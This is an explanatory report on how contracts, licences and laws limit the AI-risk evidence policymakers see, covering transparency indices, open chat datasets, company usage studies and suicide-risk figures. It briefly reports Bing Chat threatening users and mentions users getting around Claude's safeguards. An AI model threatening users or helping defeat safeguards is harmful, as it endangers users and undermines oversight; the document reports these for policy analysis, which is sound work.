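# How access and licensing terms decide which AI risk evidence reaches policymakers

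## How evidence about AI risk reaches policymakers

Access terms are the conditions in a contract, licence, terms of service or law that govern who may see a piece of evidence and what they may do with it. They are unusually important in AI policy because private companies hold most of the records that would show what AI systems can do, how people use them and how they fail. A company that runs a chatbot has the conversations, the results of its own safety tests, its users' complaints and its engineers' notes on what went wrong during development. Legislators, regulators and courts see some of this, often late and often in someone else's summary.

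Outsiders can rarely produce the same evidence as AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that companies made over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who can't afford to build a model to study depends on the access a developer grants.

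### From raw record to policy

AI developers hold the most evidence about AI risk. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists material that only the companies have: logs of users' exchanges with the models, reports of safety incidents, data for fine-tuning (the later training that shapes how a model behaves) and the results of internal tests. Holding this material is only part of their advantage. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of legal disputes, counts seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who request evidence from them. Two are computing power and software tools, which a claimant may lack even after receiving the company's files.

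Other organisations hold narrower evidence. A payroll processor has hiring and wage records that can show whether employers are cutting jobs that AI can do. Outside evaluators, which test a developer's models or review its safety claims, have their own findings, though a contract with the developer may limit what they can publish. Governments have confidential filings and the results of tests that their own institutes run.

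On its way to a policymaker the evidence changes form, and what a reader can check changes with it.

| Form | What a reader can check | Terms that commonly apply |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset of individual records | Nearly everything, including questions the collector never asked | Licence, data-protection law, approval of each research project |
| Test result | The score, and the method if the tester describes it | Terms of service, non-disclosure agreement, secrecy of the test questions |
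| Risk report (a developer's own published assessment of the dangers of its models) | The developer's reasoning, as far as the text gives the evidence for it | The developer's choice of contents; redaction, the removal of passages before publication |
| Confidential filing | For the public, nothing; for officials, whatever the law lets them demand | Statute, and duties of secrecy on the officials |
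| Expert summary | Whether the cited sources support the statement | Few of its own, but it inherits the limits of every source it cites |

Suppose a company sorts its users' conversations into categories and publishes the share in each. These are aggregate data, which give counts and shares without the individual records. Nobody outside the company can then sort the conversations differently, and an expert who cites the shares also passes on the company's categories.

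Even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although laws require some disclosures, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report, published in July 2026, presents the first findings of a panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Access and licensing terms can also be hard to study. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) covers twelve evaluation projects and judges the evaluators' access and independence from outward signs because the contracts are not public.

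### Why holders restrict access

User privacy is the most defensible reason for companies to withhold usage records. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, families and employers, and the United Nations panel cites an estimate that one in four conversations concerns health or wellness. A company cannot take such records back once it has published them. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold aggregate counts. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a review by a non-profit that studies company practice, concludes that providers which host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. According to the UN panel, the field lacks a common standard for doing so, which makes it hard to compare companies' figures.

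The second reason is commercial. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate grounds for saying little about their training data: protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive advantage and making the model more secure. They add that silence can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. Strauss and colleagues put more emphasis on the risk of lawsuits. Detailed logs may reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulative behaviour, and a company that releases them gives evidence to people who might sue it. They call the resulting secrecy economically rational, which seems right and means that goodwill will not end it. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these motives is behind a trade secret claim without seeing the material in question.

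Holders withhold some evidence because it could be misused. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a tester may have to ask it to do some of the work, and a transcript in which it succeeds is a set of instructions. A description of an unrepaired security hole could be misused in the same way. This is a strong reason to withhold the transcript or the description, but a weaker one to withhold the test's overall result or the fact that it took place, and holders do not always make this distinction. Some testers also keep their questions secret because a model trained on the answers will score well even if it lacks the ability that the test should measure.

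Since the reasons differ, access need not be all or nothing. Strauss and colleagues propose tiers for high-risk uses of AI. Verified academics would receive limited samples of privacy-protected logs, accredited auditors would see more under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators would keep the power to compel the rest. Companies and researchers would get a safe harbour, a legal protection for those who act in good faith. The authors model this on the suspicious activity report, which American banks must file when they detect a possibly illicit transaction. The law forbids disclosing even that such a report exists, so a similar regime for AI could keep regulators very well informed without giving legislators any reports to read.

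### The expert summary and its cut-off date

Most legislators, or their staff, read syntheses rather than test results. The most prominent synthesis is the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments started after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, but the writing team made the final decisions about the content. The second edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a briefing by BISI, a British think tank, that is also titled *International AI Safety Report*.

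Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence "published before December 2025", which excluded later findings and any that companies had kept to themselves, however important. They acknowledged that developers leave undisclosed much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that arose during development and their models' results on internal tests. The leading companies also use more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. The harm from fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI was well documented, they found, but systematic data on its prevalence and severity was limited. They found little evidence that the measures companies take against risk are effective in the real world, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. Several jurisdictions have begun to require more disclosure, but Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to say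 how useful that would be.

The date of a measurement matters because AI changes quickly. If a capability doubled every six months and policymakers saw a measurement of it one year late, it would have doubled twice, so its true value would be four times the figure they saw. More generally, if a capability doubles every *T* months, a measurement that is *d* months old understates it by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/*T*.

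The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Year-old evidence would therefore understate the current task length by a factor of about 3.3 if the doubling time is seven months, or eight if it is four. These factors apply only to this measure, and only while the trend continues. Anyone reading the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in December 2026 will find evidence that is at least a year old. The UN panel can issue shorter thematic briefs between its annual reports, which should help, although its first comprehensive report will not appear until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

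Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting may leave people exposed to preventable harm. Access terms make the dilemma worse when the evidence already exists and the only delay is in getting permission to see it.

### What withheld results do to an average

Readers can roughly correct for delay if they know when a measurement was taken and how fast the measured quantity is changing. Selective disclosure, where the holder of evidence chooses which results to make public, is harder to correct for because readers can't tell that results are missing unless someone reports it.

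In a second invented example, ten assessments measure how often an AI system fails at some task. The failure rate is 1 percent in five of them and 3 percent in the other five, so the true mean is 2 percent. The company silently withholds three of the high results. The remaining seven, five at 1 percent and two at 3 percent, have a mean of 11/7, or about 1.6 percent. That is about a fifth below the true mean, even though every published figure is accurate.

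Now suppose that readers know three results are missing and that every rate lies between 1 and 3 percent. The seven published rates add up to 11, and the missing three add between 3 and 9, so the total for all ten lies between 14 and 20 and the true mean between 1.4 and 2.0 percent. To calculate this range, readers need to know both how many results are missing and the limits on their rates. If the missing rates could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the mean could be anywhere from 1.1 to 31.1 percent, a range too wide to be useful.

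A list of what is missing is useful even when the results must stay secret. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends something similar for outside evaluators. Their final report should tie each conclusion to its evidence and state which conditions they did not test and the limits of their access. Disagreements that the parties cannot settle should stay in the record, and a regulator or court that needs to act should get the full record.

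In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper and co-authors complain that the company never published an account of the technical and institutional choices that led to the behaviour, which other developers could have learned from.

Companies sometimes publicise bad news. In September 2026 Anthropic released a threat report on abuses of its models that it had disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, present this as the kind of concrete case that can inform policy. (One works for Partnership on AI and the other has it as a client.) They argue that governments, investors, researchers and civil society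 groups make different decisions and so need different disclosures, on a regular schedule and in comparable formats. A government can learn from cases a company has picked what kinds of abuse occur, but not how common they are, because the cases the company missed or left out do not appear.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure disclosure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce it, scoring each developer out of 100 on what it makes public about its flagship foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes). The average score in the first edition, in October 2023, was 37, according to the follow-up by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. The average rose to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that it then fell to 40, with companies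 most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens after release.

The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, a caveat included in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The new indicators cover data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, which companies disclose little about. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI also entered the ranking for the first time. The new entrants do not explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, but Meta's two scores were also based on different indicators.

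Comparisons between companies in the same year are more reliable, because all of them face the same questions. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition fall into three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points (Stanford University, 2025). The four that sell mainly to other businesses do much better. On the inputs to a model, such as data and computing power, they average about five times as many points as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may be because business customers can insist on answers, though the scores alone are not enough to establish that. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that seven of the 13 submitted reports on themselves and that the index team compiled the other six from what it could find. The scores measure how much a company discloses, not whether its model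 is safe.

Stanford HAI's survey also finds that the most capable AI systems are now the least transparent. Developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Nearly all leading developers publish their scores on capability tests, but their reporting on safety and fairness tests is patchy. The survey also gives 362 documented AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though this count can include only incidents that somebody made public.

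Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models once people use them. The reviewers found that the leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing usage information and moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, while the rest of the field had made only limited progress on incidents. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and what it may do to jobs. The prevalence of harms, serious incidents and most kinds of misuse remains unknown, though providers do report child sexual abuse material. The reviewers also see a shift towards non-public disclosure, both in companies' voluntary commitments and in recent laws.

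The topics researchers study partly reflect these access and licensing terms. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where deployed systems could do serious damage. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found 67 company papers and 217 university papers on these topics, or 4 and 6 percent of each group's output on generative AI. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and 6 on behavioural effects such as flattery and persuasion, while the universities had 53 and 16. None of the papers on behavioural effects dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with a chatbot.

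The count relies on keyword searches, which miss papers that use other words, and it stops in early 2025. The universities' share is nearly as small as the companies'. That fits the paper's explanation that academics lack data from deployed systems, but academics may also have found other subjects more rewarding. Apart from data that companies choose to release, outside researchers have had to work with public incident databases and a few open collections of chats, some of them old.

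*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents rated the importance of every transparency feature higher than its availability. Information about training data had one of the largest gaps for users, builders and policymakers alike. When asked whether independent audits of an AI system were available, 121 respondents could not say, compared with between 10 and 35 for features that users encounter directly.

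### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers disagree about how far lawmakers should go while so much evidence is missing. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, who also works on the Transparency Index, and sixteen co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. According to Casper and co-authors, who quote it to criticise it, its central claim is that science should inform AI policy and that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". The article also calls for better evidence. It proposes taxonomies of risks and possible interventions, research on marginal risk (the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible), and a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances. It also favours incident reporting and monitoring, and calls on policymakers to look into transparency requirements.

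The worry that costly rules could be based on a mistaken idea of the harm they address is reasonable, and it has influenced politics. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI bill SB 1047, he said the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science.

Casper and co-authors agree that evidence is indispensable, but they dispute the assumption that the available evidence is a fair sample. Companies disclose selectively, researchers prefer effects that are easy to measure, and much of the research comes from firms that regulation would affect. A high standard of proof therefore favors whoever controls the evidence. They compare the present debate with those over tobacco and climate change, in which industries called for more research to delay action. They also object that the article by Bommasani and his co-authors did not list the business affiliations of five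 of its seventeen authors. Its publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The history shows that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that Bommasani and his co-authors are doing so. The complaint about undeclared affiliations is fair, but it does not weaken their argument.

The more useful part of the critique is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and co-authors concede that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation. They think it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation, because that produces the missing knowledge and usually costs much less. They set out 15 evidence-seeking regulatory goals and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK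 and the US could each do more to pursue them.

Suppose that, for the invented assessments, a restriction applies only when the mean failure rate exceeds 1.8 percent. The true mean of 2 percent would trigger it, but the published mean of 1.6 percent does not. A regulator who knows about the three missing results can say only that the mean lies between 1.4 and 2.0 percent, which leaves open whether it exceeds the threshold. Under a high standard of proof, the company that withheld the results therefore escapes the restriction. A duty to hand them over would settle whether the mean exceeds 1.8 percent, and would not require prior agreement that this is the right threshold.

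The two camps may be closer on that duty than their titles suggest. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and both want more disclosure. Casper and co-authors find the 2024 milestones too vague to act on and fear that others will use them as a reason to wait. They say less about the risks of process rules, which can expose trade secrets and private data if officials mishandle the material. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by making the filings confidential, but then the regulator has the three missing results while the legislature, the press and outside researchers still work from the other seven.

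## Chat records: outside researchers and company usage data

Usage data are records of what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer or do. Nicholas (2024) argued in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the American civil liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, that policymakers lack basic information about how people use AI and that researchers need usage data to provide it. Safety tests cannot provide this information. A test can measure how often a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong, but the number of people who receive a wrong dose also depends on how many ask. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, ten million questions a month produce 10,000 wrong answers, while ten thousand questions produce ten. A health ministry would want to respond very differently to these two cases, but the test result is the same in both.

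AI companies now publish a lot about their users, but outsiders struggle to check it. In Guo's August 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Stanford doctoral student Anka Reuel says, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Researchers can either read open datasets, which cover unusual users, or rely on the companies' own studies. In 2026 Anthropic tried a third arrangement, in which outsiders wrote the questions and the company kept the chats.

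### Open datasets

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations from April to August 2023, in 154 languages and from about 210,000 internet addresses. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities collected them through a free website with 25 language models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they accepted terms of use that allowed the release of their chats. Many came to compare models, since part of the site, Chatbot Arena, showed two models' answers side by side. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. Most questions in a sample of the English chats were about coding and software. Some groups of prompts followed a single template, probably because scripts had submitted them. Zheng and colleagues warned that the mix of topics they found might not match real-world use.

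WildChat's creators gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. In return, users agreed to share their conversations. The widely used version has 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Each record includes the user's country and state and a scrambled form of their internet address, so researchers can link chats that probably came from the same person.

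WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ from each other and from ordinary traffic. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both, reports that WildChat has more creative writing and a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has a cluster of chemistry questions. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models with an unusual number of hostile and explicit prompts. An estimate of how often people abuse chatbots would probably be too high if it were based on these chats.

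The LMSYS licence allows research and commercial use but forbids trying to identify people or transferring the data to third parties, according to the summary in *Value Portrait* (2025). Researchers can therefore publish findings but not the chats behind them, and critics have to get their own copy from the source. The newest version of WildChat, by contrast, has an ODC-By licence, which lets people copy and share the data if they credit the source.

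The age of the chat records is a bigger problem than their licensing. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* came out in March 2026 and sampled chats that ended in May 2024. The mistreatment study appeared in September 2026 and used chats from 2023. Companies have replaced the models in these records several times since.

WildChat-4.8M, the later release, extends to July 2025, but the extra year is of limited use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses late in the period and discarded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid traffic that did not look like conversation. The paper's main data, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, cannot be released, so the researchers repeated their analyses on WildChat as an open baseline, a public dataset that anyone may use and check even if it is older or less representative than private data.

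Several newer collections address parts of the problem. The French government has run a site for comparing models in French since October 2024. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site had more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026. The site publishes its data under an open licence, with some limits on using the data to train models. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers 142,808 conversations that people had already made public on five platforms. It raises the concern that people who consent to recording before they start typing will behave differently. Collecting chats afterwards avoids this, but it leaves out whatever people preferred to keep private.

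Paying people for their chat histories gives a better picture of ordinary use. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans, with more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is larger, with 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026, but the university publishes only totals, which leaves readers in much the same position as readers of a company's report. One of the project's reports classifies 10.2 percent of conversations as mainly about health. Another puts the share at 22 percent because it counts emotional support and does not require health to be the main subject. Both figures may be right, but a legislator who sees only one could easily misjudge the amount of health use by a factor of two.

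Reuel also co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools seven existing datasets into 24,521 conversations with 52 models, giving researchers a wider range of systems in one place. The chats date from 2023 to 2025. They all come from volunteers, so even the pooled sample is not representative.

### Company studies

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the work people do with the company's chatbot, Claude. The first edition, in 2025, covered more than four million conversations. A model matched each one to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half. In 57 percent of cases people used Claude to support their own work, for example to learn or to refine a draft, and in 43 percent they handed the task over. The method came from *Clio* (2024), a paper on having a model summarise and group conversations so that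 analysts never read them. By the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) was sampling conversations every day and linking usage to survey answers. Outsiders get the reports and tables of aggregate data.

In September 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* announced results from 1.5 million conversations, in what the company called the largest study to date of consumer ChatGPT use. Automated classifiers sorted users' messages by topic and purpose. For a sample of users, the researchers also analysed employment and education in a data clean room, a secure system where analysts can match two sets of records but see only group totals. The public received a paper with percentages and charts, but not the messages.

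Google followed in July 2026 with *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April. Software removed personal details, Gemini models summarised the chats, and the summaries were grouped by similarity. Any group of fewer than ten users was dropped. Over 86 percent of use of the conversational products was unrelated to work. Iscenko and colleagues found no evidence in the data that AI is about to cause massive displacement of white-collar workers. Legislators will want to quote this conclusion, but the dataset excludes Google's enterprise products and the content of paid requests through its programming interface, where much of the automation may be happening. Two academic economists, Diane Coyle and David Autor, gave guidance and reviewed the work. Only a small team of researchers is allowed to use the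 final data.

David Deming, an economist who helped write OpenAI's paper and says no AI company has ever paid him, read all three sets of company studies and concluded that they agree far more than they differ. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the companies use similar methods. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which Deming co-wrote, compared measures based on chat logs with a nationally representative survey of workers and found that the log-based measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations.

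Company logs also leave out everyone who does not use the product. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reports that food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of American jobs but account for only 0.7 percent of conversations in the platform data. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of enterprise conversations. Pricing, product launches and contracts affect these shares, so a change between editions of a report may reflect different customers rather than a new use of AI.

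AI companies can also link usage to records that no volunteer dataset has. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matches weekly ChatGPT Enterprise activity to the financial records of 417 American public companies and compares these companies with 11,784 that had no matched use. An outsider could get the financial records but would need OpenAI to provide the usage data.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

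In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that three outside groups had run their own studies on Claude's usage data, and said it believed no AI company had allowed this before. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that also reviews Anthropic's claims about risk. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford labs studied the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software.

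Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the terms of the contracts but does not reproduce them. The researchers chose the questions and designed the studies. Anthropic could review their work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, the company's confidential information, and research accuracy. It had no other power to approve, change or block what they published, even if the findings embarrassed it.

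These terms are generous for the field. However, research accuracy and confidential information are grounds that can be interpreted broadly, and outsiders can't tell without the contracts who settles a dispute over either. Anthropic reports that it asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method and left the findings alone. It also paid for the analysis and chose three groups it already had relationships with, so a group that hopes to take part again has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

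The sample came from people on the free plan and two paid plans for individuals. It contained nothing from business customers or developers who build products on Claude, although business customers do a larger share of technical work. Policymakers would learn little from the pilot about what AI does inside companies.

### From a question to a percentage

The pilot ran on Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio. To use Anthropic's example, a researcher might ask, "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" The company's staff help put the question in a form the tool can run. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and writes a short answer. Software converts each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. Claude names and describes each cluster. The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts,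 and Anthropic's staff read the rest. The researcher gets the names, descriptions and counts, and can calculate the percentage from the counts. For a multiple-choice question, the tool tallies Claude's answers instead of clustering them.

The wording of the researcher's question can introduce errors. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic's guidance, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running, and Claude concludes that a user who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit down. If the researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't offer "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every one, and the resulting table will make problems seem constant.

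Claude can also introduce errors when it describes the clusters. Its instructions slightly favour descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear, and it tends to choose the most negative interpretation. It can label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". One topic may split across several clusters because Claude worded its answers differently, and a second run on the same chats would produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster per question, although about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic.

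Anthropic had tested the tool's accuracy in 2024 and found that the assigned cluster did not clearly describe about 3 percent of conversations. Those tests covered conversation topics. The company never validated the tool on questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, and it tells readers not to cite the published accuracy figures for them. Many of the Stanford and Oxford groups' questions were of this unvalidated kind.

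Anthropic's staff deal with these problems by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do that, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats and see whether Claude had answered sensibly. Some questions that did well there then produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic says this is because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use and Claude's traffic does not.

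A difference in the mix of conversations is enough to cause this, even if Claude is equally accurate on both. Let *p* be the true share of conversations with some feature, such as a distressed user. Claude catches a fraction *s* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others. The published share is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose, for illustration, that Claude catches 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. If 20 percent of the WildChat users are distressed, the measured share is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.8, or 20.4 percent. A researcher who reads the flagged chats will find that 88 percent were flagged correctly and reasonably decide that the question works. If only 1 percent of the Claude users are distressed, the same question produces a measured share of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99, or about 3.9 percent, nearly four times the true share. About three-quarters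 of the flagged conversations are then wrongly flagged, but nobody is allowed to read them to check.

One wording error reached the final results. Anthropic removed an entire question from Oxford's data because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the cluster descriptions misleading. Staff suspected this from reading the descriptions. Both they and the researchers would have found it much harder to spot a mistake that produced plausible descriptions.

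The difficulty extends beyond the pilot. OpenAI's researchers also used WildChat messages to compare their classifiers with human readers, again with good reason, because people had agreed to make those messages public. The companies need an open dataset to check their private measurements, but the best one available is not very representative of their users.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's staff read every cluster before they released it. They shared most of those that described misuse of Claude, on the grounds that the public should know about it, and withheld descriptions of how users got around the safeguards. The researchers were told which clusters had changed and why. Anthropic published these figures for the open-ended questions:

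| Group | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford row leaves out the question that Anthropic dropped completely. The figures also appear to combine all of a group's open-ended questions, so a single question could have lost more than the average.

Because Anthropic reports how much is missing, readers can judge the effect. A gap of about 4 percent could hardly overturn a finding about half of all conversations, but it could greatly change an estimate of how often people defeat Claude's safeguards, which regulators are likely to ask about. Anthropic could publish a count of the affected conversations for each question without revealing any method.

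The company also published the clusters the researchers received on Hugging Face. Other people can now use them to check whether the write-ups are fair, but they can't check how fairly the clusters represent the chats.

### First findings

Only Stanford's SALT Lab had its write-up ready when Anthropic announced the pilot. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an account on a privacy consultancy's site, says that the lab asked 17 questions about 249,834 conversations. The lab found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them, most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money. Consequential tasks are those that affect others or are hard to undo, and earlier research had suggested that people keep these for themselves and delegate minor ones to AI. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, the person set the direction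 and Claude assisted. People usually adapted what Claude produced.

If the first result holds up, it matters for consumer protection, because it means ordinary users rely on a chatbot for things that could make them lose money or legal rights. But the result depends on what Claude classifies as consequential. A tendency to overrate how serious conversations are could inflate the share, and the size of that effect is unknown.

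In the Oxford group's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, and a cheerful user may bring out a warm reply just as easily as a warm reply may cheer up a user. Claude also rated both the users' positivity and the warmth of the replies.

METR is estimating how much time coding tools save. It uses Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compares that with the time the work took. Newer models appear to save users more time. METR checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. But if Claude's estimates were always double the true time, the correlation would be perfect and every estimated speed-up would be twice what it should be. The comparison between older and newer models would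 still hold under such a constant error, provided that people gave both the same kinds of task.

METR's proposal resembled a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic was doing itself. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economists and considers the overlap useful because two teams can draw their own conclusions from similar data. That can expose mistakes in reasoning, but it is less likely to expose mistakes in measurement if both teams rely on Claude to read the sessions.

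### How far aggregate data answer the privacy objection

Most of the privacy objection to sharing chats does not apply to aggregate data. Anthropic asked specialists at Imperial College London to attack the clusters before publication. They had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits and permission to use anything a member of the public could find, and they could not identify any user. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description closely resembled the project's own wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, but it plans to require many more users per cluster.

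Readers can also infer small numbers from the figures that are shown. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. The tool hides the last category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. The company treats this as harmful only if it helps to expose a person or an organisation.

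Raising the minimum number of users per cluster can hide rare uses from policymakers. If a cluster needs at least *k* users and the sample has *n* conversations, each from a different user, a use must make up at least *k*/*n* of the sample to appear. With 250,000 conversations, that share is 1 in 25,000 for a minimum of ten users and 1 in 250 for a minimum of 1,000. The most serious uses of a chatbot are often rare, so a higher minimum removes them first. They include conversations with people in crisis, for which OpenAI has published its own figures. A multiple-choice question about a known harm can help because it counts scattered cases together, but researchers have to think of the harm in advance.

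Aggregation also doesn't help people who object to being studied at all. For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. The appendix mentions no such condition for Claude.ai. WildChat's users, by contrast, knew they were giving their conversations away.

Nicholas's gap is therefore narrower than it was in 2024, mostly for common uses by individual consumers. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive and has not decided how far to expand it. A cheap improvement would be to ask some Claude users for permission to let approved researchers read their chats. With a random sample of 400 such chats, a researcher could estimate the share of conversations Claude misread to within about five percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, but they would at least be using Claude. *When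 AI Becomes Hard to Understand* drew on a panel of more than 2,600 Americans who shared months of their chat histories for payment, which suggests that enough people would agree.

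## Chatbots and suicide risk: a company figure, official orders and court files

Volunteers who share their chats with researchers may well hold back those about suicide, so most evidence about users in crisis has to come from AI companies. OpenAI has published some estimates voluntarily. The US Federal Trade Commission and the state of California have used legal powers to get information, and a court has made OpenAI give 20 million chats to newspapers that are suing it. The access terms matter more than the amount of data, since lawmakers have learned almost nothing about suicide from the 20 million chats.

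### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment in a given week.

| Sign in the chats | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
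| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI gave only the percentages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, and 0.15 percent of that is 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

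OpenAI got these numbers by writing detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like, reviewing its definitions with outside experts and using a system that flags conversations. It warned that the estimates could change substantially, because small differences in method have a large effect when such conversations are rare. The company has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

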